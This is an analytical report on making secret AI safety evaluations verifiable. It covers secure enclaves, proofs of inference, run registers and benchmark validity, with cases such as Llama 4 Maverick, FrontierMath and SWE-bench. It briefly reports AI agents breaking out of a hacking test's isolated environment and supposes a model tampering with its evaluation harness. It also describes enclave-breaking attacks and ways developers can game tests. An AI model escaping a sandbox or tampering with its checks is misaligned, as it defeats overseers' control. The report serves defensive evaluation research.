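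The general design that Trask and colleagues present sends only aggregate metrics to the evaluator, but in AVERI's test the evaluator received the model's outputs. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses and that neither evaluator could see the weights. Because AVERI's staff did the scoring outside the enclave, the attestation doesn't cover it. If someone ran the invented test this way, the attestation would support the 200 replies, but readers would have to take the evaluator's word for the count of 66, as they do with FlashProve.

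The pilot is evidence that organisations with real secrets can agree on such a procedure and complete it. It gives no information about how safe the model is, because Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test. The model was also no longer new. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the version it lists to 17 June 2025, 14 months before the announcement. The model fitted on one graphics processor, but larger models need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections as their next step.

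They also speculate about tests of hacking skill. They expect that if a model tampered with its harness or weights, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the measurements they describe happen as each layer loads, so detecting a change to a running program would require another mechanism.

### Two earlier experiments

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Nothing in the trial was secret. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute provided five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed all the code, and the researcher who proposed the test received the results.

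The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest went into writing the test and agreeing on it. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. One approval can cover 200 items as easily as five, but the parties need a new approval whenever the evaluator wants to change its code.

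*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that lets the public check more. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the data. The developer and the auditor then load their encrypted files into an enclave, which runs the test and produces one aggregated result. The enclave signs an attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and records it in a public log. When a customer uses the model in another enclave, every reply comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score. Trask and colleagues mention no public log for the Gemini pilot.

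The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit the limited memory. The scheme can do this compression inside an enclave and attest that the compressed model came from the original, but someone still has to show that it performs as well. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, against 58.9% for a less compressed version on a graphics processor. On the invented test, that loss would be 15 items, far more than the margin of four.

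The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, about a hundredth of the graphics processor's speed. Schnabl and colleagues list the price of 100,000 tokens as $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave therefore multiplied the cost by 2.2, and using processor cores instead of a graphics processor multiplied it by about 22. Their summary gives 21.7 as the cost relative to graphics processors, but the listed prices imply that the enclave cost about 48 times as much. At this speed and price, the invented test of 4 million tokens would take 25 days and cost $232. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on graphics processors with enclave functions could cut the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's figure is far lower, at less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues publish no measurement of their own that could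 settle which is closer.

### Who would have to collude

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break an enclave, and that a user who considers this unlikely can be very confident in the result. The argument is reasonable for an ordinary customer, since Intel would be risking its whole business to help one cloud company look at a customer's data. But it assumes that the cloud company, the chip maker and the party with a motive to cheat are separate. The table shows how far that was true in the three experiments.

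| | 2024 trial | Attestable Audits | Gemini pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the model | Anthropic (public model) | Schnabl and colleagues (public model) | Google |
| Whose cloud | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Whose enclave hardware | AMD and Nvidia | Amazon | Intel and Nvidia |
| Who vouched for the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Amazon | Google |
| Real secrets at stake | None | None | Weights and prompts |

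In the Gemini pilot, Google had an interest in the result, ran the cloud, and published the enclave's operating system, including the reference hashes. The source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because Google's private signing keys go into it. AVERI therefore could not rebuild that system from source and compare the hashes. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation, which, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, requires more trust in Google.

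So Google might not have needed Intel's or Nvidia's help to read the prompts. It could have published an altered operating system, or had its service approve a false attestation. Nothing suggests that it did either. Both would have been deliberate frauds, probably involving several employees, and would have gained Google only some benchmark prompts. But Isaac and colleagues claim that cryptography can verify the secrecy of both sides' data, and the technical paper does not fully support that claim for the evaluators' data. The pilot replaced Google's promise not to log prompts with an arrangement that would be much harder to abuse, but Google still operated most of it.

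The evaluators also took on more risk than Google. They had to send their prompts to a machine owned by the company they were testing, while Google's weights never left Google's cloud.

Using a cloud that neither party owns, with attestation services run by other companies, would bring the practice closer to the theory. The 2024 trial did this, although it had nothing to protect. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues add that anyone both parties trust could run the attestation service. In the Nitro prototype, by contrast, Amazon is both the cloud company and the hardware vendor, so defeating the protections would not require companies to collude.

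Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on enclaves from several vendors. A reader could then accept the score if they trust any one of the vendors, and a forged result on one machine would not match the results from the others. But repeating the test weakens secrecy, because every enclave holds a copy of the weights and the test, so breaking one is enough to leak both. If the test contains hazardous items, a leak could do more harm than doubt about the score would.

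### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that break enclaves by physically interfering with a server's memory. According to SecurityWeek, two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, also works on the newer type and affects the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD, the same product families that the Gemini pilot and the 2024 trial relied on. It also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. SC Media reports that the researchers could extract cryptographic keys, including those for attestation. Someone with an attestation key could sign an attestation for software that never ran in an enclave.

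The attacker needs physical access to the machine. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes the TEE.fail attack as cheap and simple, but adds that the attacker must also have compromised the core of the server's operating system. Remote hackers will rarely meet both conditions.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, the list of dangers the products are supposed to withstand. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. AMD also excludes some attacks that need no physical access. In its bulletin on *TDXRay*, a study of how the host machine can trace an Intel enclave's memory use, AMD classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for its own enclaves.

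The vendors' position makes sense if the danger comes from hackers or other customers of the same cloud. In an AI evaluation, the danger may come from the company hosting the machine, which has physical access to the server and controls its operating system. Schnabl and colleagues say their design withstands attackers who can copy a machine's memory, which is more than Intel and AMD promise for their products. A developer that hosts its own evaluation would have a stronger motive to attack the hardware if the result could block an important release than if it concerned an old model and a general safety benchmark.

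Moving the machine to a neutral site with guards and inspections would make such an attack harder, but would require trusting the people who run the site. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose changing the hardware instead. They would seal each AI chip, all its memory and a second processor for verification in one enclosure. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the chips would erase their secrets, including the signing key. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it, and would have to resist attacks by those states. The proposal is meant for international agreements, with private evaluations as one use. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

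### What an evaluator loses when only a score comes out

Sending out a single number protects both sides well. The developer can be sure that neither weights nor dangerous replies leave in the output. But the evaluator in the invented test would learn only that the model solved 66 items, and couldn't find out why it failed the other 134. The model might have lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, run out of tokens or given a correct answer in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise.

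Schnabl and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The model in the enclave scored 51.4% on the general knowledge test, or 57.4% excluding replies that the scoring program could not read, which implies that about a tenth of the replies were unreadable. They could discover this because they controlled the whole experiment. An auditor who received only the aggregate result would have taken 51.4% as the model's ability. In the invented test, a tenth of the replies is 20 items, five times the margin that keeps the model below the ceiling.

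The evaluator also has fewer chances to improve the test. It writes its code against a mock model with invented contents, so it first uses the real model in the run that counts. If the prompts are poor, it has to change them, get another approval if the code changes too, and rerun the test with only a total to guide it. Testers who use a developer's ordinary interface can read a reply and adjust the next prompt within seconds. Testers need transcripts, and sometimes the weights, to find out what a model can do.

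The parties choose what leaves the enclave, so none of this is inevitable. AVERI received the full replies and could examine them. Google gave up little by sharing them, since anyone who tests a model through its interface also sees its replies. An evaluator that receives the replies has to keep any dangerous ones secure. It could also have the replies scored inside the enclave and receive a copy, so that the attestation covers the count and people can check it for mistakes. This requires a scoring program, so a test that depends on human judgement will still have a step outside the enclave.

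Enclaves could give evaluators more access than they usually have. Trask and colleagues note that some safety tests need the weights, such as tests that examine a model's internal activity while it answers. An evaluator could submit code for such an analysis and receive only the findings. The developer would have to approve that code and would probably want the output to be small, because a large enough output could leak the weights.

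## Which manipulations and disputes these guarantees remove

Proofs of inference and enclaves produce a record that would be very hard for a developer to forge. This record is most useful when developers have done something it would expose, or when others suspect them of it. Most documented cases come from ordinary benchmarks, where the developer wants a high score, but the same manipulations would help a developer get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

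### Testing one model and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, the open model on which Anthropic later tested FlashProve. Meta had entered a version of it on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But users noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the website.

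LMArena, which ran the website, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised to appeal to voters. LMArena then ranked the released version too. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, and reproduces a user's post that puts it in 32nd place.

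In Meta's defence, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the entry had the word "Experimental" in its name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Yann LeCun, then about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

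A commitment to the tested weights would have exposed the difference. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this works even for a client who can only send prompts. Maverick's weights are public, so anyone could have hashed the downloaded file and compared the result with a value published next to the score. LMArena would also have needed a proof of inference or an attestation to be sure the answers its visitors saw came from the committed weights. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

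A hash comparison shows that something changed, but not how much. The hash will differ whether the developer compressed the weights, did a little more safety training or swapped in another model, so someone has to decide which changes require a new test. The weights alone also don't determine a model's behaviour, so if the commitment leaves out the system prompt (the standing instructions the provider puts before every conversation), a developer can change the answers without changing the hash.

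Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants to list a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public will get an identical one. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. A cryptographic commitment would give Arena a way to check that confirmation.

### Choosing the best variant in private

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that Meta tested 27 unnamed variants there leading up to the Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A provider could see how its variants scored, publish the best and withdraw the rest.

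This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. Each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote on which prompts, so the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

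The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the gain fades as new votes come in, and that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlap. Both sides have an interest in the answer, including Singh's team, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

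LMArena is right that the gap between the identical entries was noise, but a provider that publishes only its best result benefits from noise. The reassurance that the gain fades doesn't apply to a secret evaluation, which usually ends when the model has answered the last item. In the invented test of 200 items, chance alone typically moves the score by about 3 percentage points, and the reported 33% is only 2 points below the ceiling.

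Commitments and proofs do not by themselves prevent selective reporting. The developer can commit to all 27 variants, prove the score of each one and publish only one proof.

### Items the developer has already seen

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that was still being finished. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying.

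Epoch's associate director said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contributing mathematician asked how anyone could check this and doubted that putting the agreement in writing would help much.

Cryptography can partly address the risk that a developer trains its model on the evaluation problems. The developer could use the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built to prove that none of the problems occurs in its training data, or it could commit to its weights before it receives the problems. The order matters because a provider that sees the test first has time to fit its model to it, as in the certification procedure that Luck and colleagues describe, where the provider sees the audit data before committing to a model.

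These measures wouldn't have settled the FrontierMath dispute. An enclave hides items from a developer during the test, but OpenAI already had the problems because it owned them. Participants in the discussion also pointed out that a company could use the problems without training on them, by running the benchmark on many small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raised the score.

Later results give no sign that OpenAI's access helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% of those OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch had held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight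 of the hardest problems, five of which were among the 20 that Epoch had held back. But the comparison is weak because the main set has only 53 held-back solutions, so a gap would need to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

Test items can also enter the training data by accident. Trask and colleagues argue that contracts and promises not to log prompts may not prevent this. They cite 2026 research that found contamination raises scores more in larger models. Enclaves are a good remedy, provided the evaluator wrote the items and has never shown them to the developer.

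### Scores and items changed after the run

Proofs of inference and attestations work best against the simplest fraud, in which a developer invents a score. Meta's case was different, since LeCun's complaint was about which models the team had tested. But outsiders can't rule out that a score was invented if they can't reproduce it, and an honest developer can't easily clear itself either. An Epoch mathematician wrote in the FrontierMath discussion that he believed OpenAI's 25% but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

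In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, which was about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* gives two innocent explanations for the gap between this and OpenAI's earlier score. The earlier score came from a prerelease version of the model, and the problem set had changed. If OpenAI and Epoch had published commitments with their scores, readers could have seen that the model and the problems were different, but not how much of the gap each change explained.

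Commitments also protect audits held long after the event. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, warn that the parties to an audit may alter their data or model beforehand, by accident or on purpose, and the auditor would then not be examining the original. Their system, Arc, gives each client a short cryptographic receipt that links the training data, the model and the prediction. An auditor who later gets altered files can tell they don't match the receipt.

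Some changes to a test are legitimate corrections. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, because 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes. If Epoch had committed to the original problems and been unable to replace them, it would have had to keep a faulty test. A sensible scheme would let the evaluator publish a new commitment and report scores for both versions.

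An open correction can still be dishonest. Suppose that the model in the invented test solved 74 of the 200 items, or 37%, which is above the ceiling. The developer reviews only the 74 solved items, finds 8 with ambiguous wording and removes them. The model has now solved 66 of 192 items, or 34.4%, and passes. All 8 items may be flawed, but the developer didn't look for flaws among the 126 that the model failed. The remedy is a rule that reviewers must not know which items the model solved. A commitment can't impose that rule, but it does stop the developer from removing the items in secret.

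The table sets the cases side by side.

| Manipulation or dispute | Case | What the guarantees can do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model is not the tested one | Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Expose any change to the weights | Changes to prompts or filters that the commitment doesn't cover |
| The developer publishes the best of many variants | Meta's 27 private variants, 2025 | Nothing, unless the developer has to register every run | Trial runs on similar items |
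| The developer has seen the items | OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, disclosed in 2024 and 2025 | Hide the items during the test; expose training after the commitment | Access by contract; practice on similar questions |
| The developer is suspected of inventing a score | OpenAI's 25% for o3 against Epoch's 10%, 2025 | Prove each score and show which files changed | Disagreement about which version matters |
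| The items change after the run | Epoch's FrontierMath corrections, 2026 (legitimate) | Expose secret changes | Open but one-sided corrections |

### Ten runs and one valid proof

Suppose that the model's true success rate on items of this kind is 40%, well above the 35% ceiling. In one run on 200 independent items it would solve 80 on average, but it would sometimes have bad luck. The chance that it solves 69 or fewer, and so passes, is

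$$P(X \le 69) = \sum_{k=0}^{69}\binom{200}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{200-k} \approx 0.064$$

The chance that a single run passes is about 6.4%. If the developer does ten runs, the chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-0.064)^{10}$, or about 48%. With 27 runs it is about 83%. The developer can then publish the lucky run with a valid proof, because the model did produce that score on those items.

The calculation assumes that each run uses fresh items. Repeated runs on the same 200 items would vary less, and a model that always picks its highest-scoring token would get the same total every time. To get a different score, a developer would then have to vary something else, such as the prompt, the random numbers or the model version.

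Reporting all ten runs would solve the problem, because the average of ten independent runs would fall below 35% only about two times in a million.

### Registering every run before it starts

Before each run, the developer would enter commitments to the weights, the harness and the items in a public register, together with the scoring rule and the ceiling. After the run, it would add the score and the proof. If an entry had no score, readers would know that a run took place and that the developer hadn't published the result.

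The log must be impossible to edit afterwards. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a way to audit secret government access to encrypted data. It combines commitments and zkSNARKs in a record that prevents back-dating and keeps its contents private. A similar design would suit secret evaluations, where the public must be able to count the runs without seeing the test items.

A developer could also stop a run that is going badly and blame a technical fault. Lycklama and colleagues face a similar problem, since a party could avoid failing an audit by quietly crashing it. Arc therefore identifies whoever caused the interruption. In an evaluation, an interrupted run could be logged as a failure unless the evaluator agrees that the fault was genuine.

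A log can't record a run that nobody enters, so someone has to enforce registration. If the developer has never had the test items, the evaluator can do this by sending them to the enclave only after checking that the run is in the log. The developer then couldn't run the test any other way. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had similar control over the MLCommons prompts because it encrypted them itself.

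If the developer wrote the test or already has the items, no outsider is in that position. Enforcement would then fall to a regulator or an auditor with the power to inspect the developer's computing records, question its staff and impose penalties. A developer could also evade the register by running a different test each time and citing only the one with a good result. To prevent that, the authority would have to specify in advance which tests count.

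Singh and colleagues asked LMArena, the private organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each provider to a fixed number of variants at a time, for example three. LMArena adopted part of this. Under its current policy, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and the score will be published. It still shares results for unreleased models privately with the provider, which may test several variants and withdraw them. LMArena defends private testing as a way for providers to find their best model. That is a reasonable defence for a chatbot ranking but a poor one for a safety test, where the developer might be looking for the variant that hides the most.

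Good testers try many prompts before they settle on one, and registering each trial as if it were the final test would discourage them from doing so. If trials are exempt, a developer can use them to find the prompts that make the model perform worst. The log could include trials under a separate label, which would at least show how many there were.

### Showing that a rule was followed

Lawyers and computer scientists had already asked what such evidence is worth when people disagree about the rule itself. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) consider computers that make decisions about people. Their central idea is procedural regularity, which their 2016 summary of the same name defines as decisions "made under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". They argue that an authority can often demonstrate this with only partial transparency.

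*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes Kroll's protocol for this. The authority commits to its secret rule, $y$, before making any decisions. For a person with data $x$ and outcome $z$, it then places commitments to both in a public log that nobody can edit, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces that outcome from that data, or $f(x,y)=z$. The person can check that the data and outcome are correct and that the rule is the one committed to at the start. A person who was treated differently can file a claim, using a message signed by the authority as evidence.

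These guarantees don't make the rule a good one, but the argument is that they still improve the dispute. Someone who has been refused a loan can argue about the rule without first having to prove that the bank made an exception in their case. In a talk also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll presents the cryptographic evidence as material for political, legal and social oversight, which then has to judge the policy. The article's abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, adds that such tools lead people to consider the effects of decision rules more carefully.

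The invented 35% ceiling is a contestable rule of this kind. If the developer enters the ceiling in the log before the test, a critic can still say that 35% is far too high, or that the whole test is beside the point. But the critic can check that the developer didn't raise the ceiling from 30% after seeing the score, and the developer can't remove awkward items under a rule made up afterwards.

The comparison is limited because a bank applies its rule to thousands of people, and much of the value of consistency lies in treating them alike. A safety test covers one model at a time, so registering a single test gives less of this benefit. The benefit grows if the same test and ceiling apply to successive models or to several developers. Everyone would then see a developer raise its ceiling from 35% to 45% just before testing a stronger model.

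### How much the whole claim gains

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much these guarantees can add to a safety claim. Suppose an outsider judges a 0.7 chance that the test items measure the danger, a 0.6 chance that the testers brought out the model's full strength, and a 0.8 chance that the conclusion follows from the score. If these conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.336. Multiplying this by the chance that the record is honest and complete gives the chance that all four conditions hold.

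For a well-known developer with a reputation to lose, the outsider might put integrity at 0.95, which gives the whole chain a 0.32 chance of holding. Proofs and a complete register might raise integrity to 0.999 and the chain's chance to 0.34. Improving elicitation from 0.6 to 0.7 instead would raise that chance to 0.37. If the outsider thinks the developer is as likely to lie as not, integrity starts at 0.5 and the chain at 0.17, and the same proofs and register would double that chance.

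The doubling assumes that the links are independent, which is doubtful here because a developer willing to invent a score is probably also willing to choose weak items or lazy prompts. If proofs stop it from inventing the score and it turns to those methods instead, its safety claim is no more reliable than before. In the worst case, every dishonest developer does this and the chance stays at 0.17. The gain therefore depends on how much harder it is to cheat with the items and prompts than with the numbers. It is harder if outside experts write the items and run the test, but hardly harder if the developer does both.

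The product also treats each link as either sound or broken. The 0.34 is the chance that the evidence supports the claim. The chance that the model is safe may be higher, because a mediocre test can still lead to the right conclusion.

Integrity guarantees are therefore most useful between parties who suspect each other of fraud but have another way to settle what counts as a good test. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes similar situations in law, such as companies that must share secrets to negotiate a deal, even though the other side could use those secrets against them if it fails. In AI, the clearest example is an agreement between rival developers or states to hold back models above a certain level of capability. They could negotiate the test together, but neither would trust the other to report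 the score. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report expects strong demand for credible evidence in such a case. It also warns that attestations are probably not enough when a hostile state controls the data centre, and suggests adding outside measurements, such as the building's power consumption.

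## Whether the test measures the danger

Rival developers who negotiate a test together can use proofs to check each other's scores, but they still need a reason to believe that the test measures the danger they worry about. In the rough calculation with invented figures, the outsider put the chance that it does at 0.7, and commitments, proofs and enclaves don't change that figure.

### What a commitment to a poor test fixes

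Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a test into the phenomenon, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim people make from the score. For example, in a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly.

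In the invented test, the phenomenon is the ability to help someone do serious harm, the task is answering 200 questions, the metric is the share of correct answers, and the claim is "safe to release". A commitment fixes the task, and a proof of the score covers the metric. Neither shows that the task measures the phenomenon, because the task is chosen before either is made. If all 200 questions were about school chemistry, every statement in the certificate would be true, but the score would be almost no evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

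Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Content validity means that the test covers every important part of what it is meant to measure, so a test that covers planning an attack but none of the practical work would lack it. Ecological validity concerns whether the test resembles real situations, and predictive validity concerns whether it forecasts what happens in them. Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that they don't agree with tests of different things. If scores on a weapons test rose and fell exactly with scores on general knowledge, the weapons test might be measuring general knowledge. Cryptographic proofs could make the scores in such a comparison trustworthy, but someone still has to decide which tests to compare.

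The Gemini pilot illustrates why it matters exactly what a test measures. AVERI used prompts from a benchmark described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which measures how well a chatbot resists prompts designed to draw out harmful replies in 12 categories of hazard. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it misses hazards that develop over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation system can guarantee safety. A good grade is evidence that the chatbot refuses, but the model may still have dangerous knowledge that someone could get at another way. An attestation would look the same whether the developer used the grade to claim that its chatbot refuses or that its model lacks the capability.

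### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of language-model benchmarks show that their tests are valid. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that were clearly off the subject, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each article's phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

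Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Contested definitions were common in tests of whether a model behaves as people want, which often measure something like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% chose some of their items because they were easy to get, and 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

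Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design captured what users want. About a third compared the results with human performance, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. The comparison with a realistic setting is probably the most important for a claim about danger, because the public cares about what happens outside the test.

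The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist venues, so it would miss most secret evaluations of dangerous capabilities and can't show how good they are. Biosecurity specialists may write better test items than the average academic team, and they have strong reasons to take care. But the articles in the review had to satisfy referees, and other researchers could criticize most of their benchmarks. A secret test may have had neither kind of scrutiny, and an outsider can't find out whether it did.

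### Faults in tests already in use

SWE-bench is a widely used programming test. Each task gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, and automatic tests check whether the model's change solves it. Some of the original tasks were impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a cleaned-up version. OpenAI linked this work to its assessment of dangerous capabilities, where it wanted to avoid overestimating or underestimating a model.

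SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version, also had many faults. By early 2026 the best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected working solutions. That means at least 16.4% of the full set of 500 had this fault. The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems that OpenAI had reason to suspect.

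OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited this benchmark, found about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the tasks came from real projects, which made some of them too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

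If 30% of the public tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Faulty tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, for example when a model has memorised the only answer that an unreasonable test accepts.

Tests written by experts can also contain bad questions. Professional mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI found errors in 42% of them, 18 months after OpenAI announced its first headline score on the set. The software around a test can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test's supposedly isolated environment.

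In the invented test, a fault rate of 30% would mean 60 bad items. If those items reject correct answers, all 66 of the model's passes came from the other 140 items, a score of 47%. At the lowest fault rate consistent with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 33 items would be bad, and the model would have passed 66 of the other 167, or 39.5%. Both scores are above the 35% ceiling, although the proof that the model passed 66 of 200 items remains valid.

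These are the worst cases for that kind of fault, since the model might have passed some of the bad items by luck or from memory. But the developer's incentives make errors in this direction more worrying. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified because progress on it had slowed, and a company losing points to bad tests will want to find them. A developer whose model has just scored below a danger ceiling benefits from every item that wrongly rejects a correct answer, so it has little reason to look for such items.

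### Who can find a fault in a secret test

Outsiders could check the SWE-bench tasks because they were public. In the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person reports auditing the whole set alone and finding that models could not reasonably solve 15% to 24% of the cases. Some tests, for example, accepted a solution only if it used the names the original programmers had chosen for parts of the program. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. This is a single self-reported audit, and its estimate is lower than OpenAI's, but anyone who doubts either figure can check the tasks.

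Nobody could do this with the invented test. Only its author, any experts the author invites, and perhaps the developer could find a fault, and all of them may have reasons to keep quiet. An author who admits that a third of the items are bad casts doubt on every score it has published, and a hired expert may want to be hired again. The FrontierMath corrections show that the owner of a mostly secret test can find and announce its own errors, but outsiders had to wait until Epoch AI did so.

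Publishing the items has a drawback, because models may then see them in training. OpenAI's audit also found that this had happened with some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private. They also recommend studying models' errors to see whether failures come from a lack of the skill or from something else, such as the required answer format. When a test is secret, only the few people who have the transcripts can study those errors.

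One compromise is to publish a test's plan and keep its items secret. MLCommons does this with AILuminate. Its public standard defines each hazard and explains how to judge a reply, although many of the prompts are hidden. Readers can then object that a category is missing or a definition is too narrow, but they can't check whether the hidden prompts fit the plan.

### Test scores and laboratory work

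Even a test without faulty items may fail to predict what people can do with a model. Safety researchers call the difference a model makes to someone's success at a harmful task, compared with the other help available, uplift. A model could answer most written questions about a laboratory procedure and still be unable to guide a beginner whose experiment keeps failing for reasons the beginner can't describe.

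Hong and colleagues tested uplift directly in a randomised laboratory trial published in 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do biology laboratory work either with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with the models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that chance could hide a large effect. If the models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The result also covers only complete success, so it is weak evidence about whether the models helped people get further than they would have alone. Developers have since released much stronger models.

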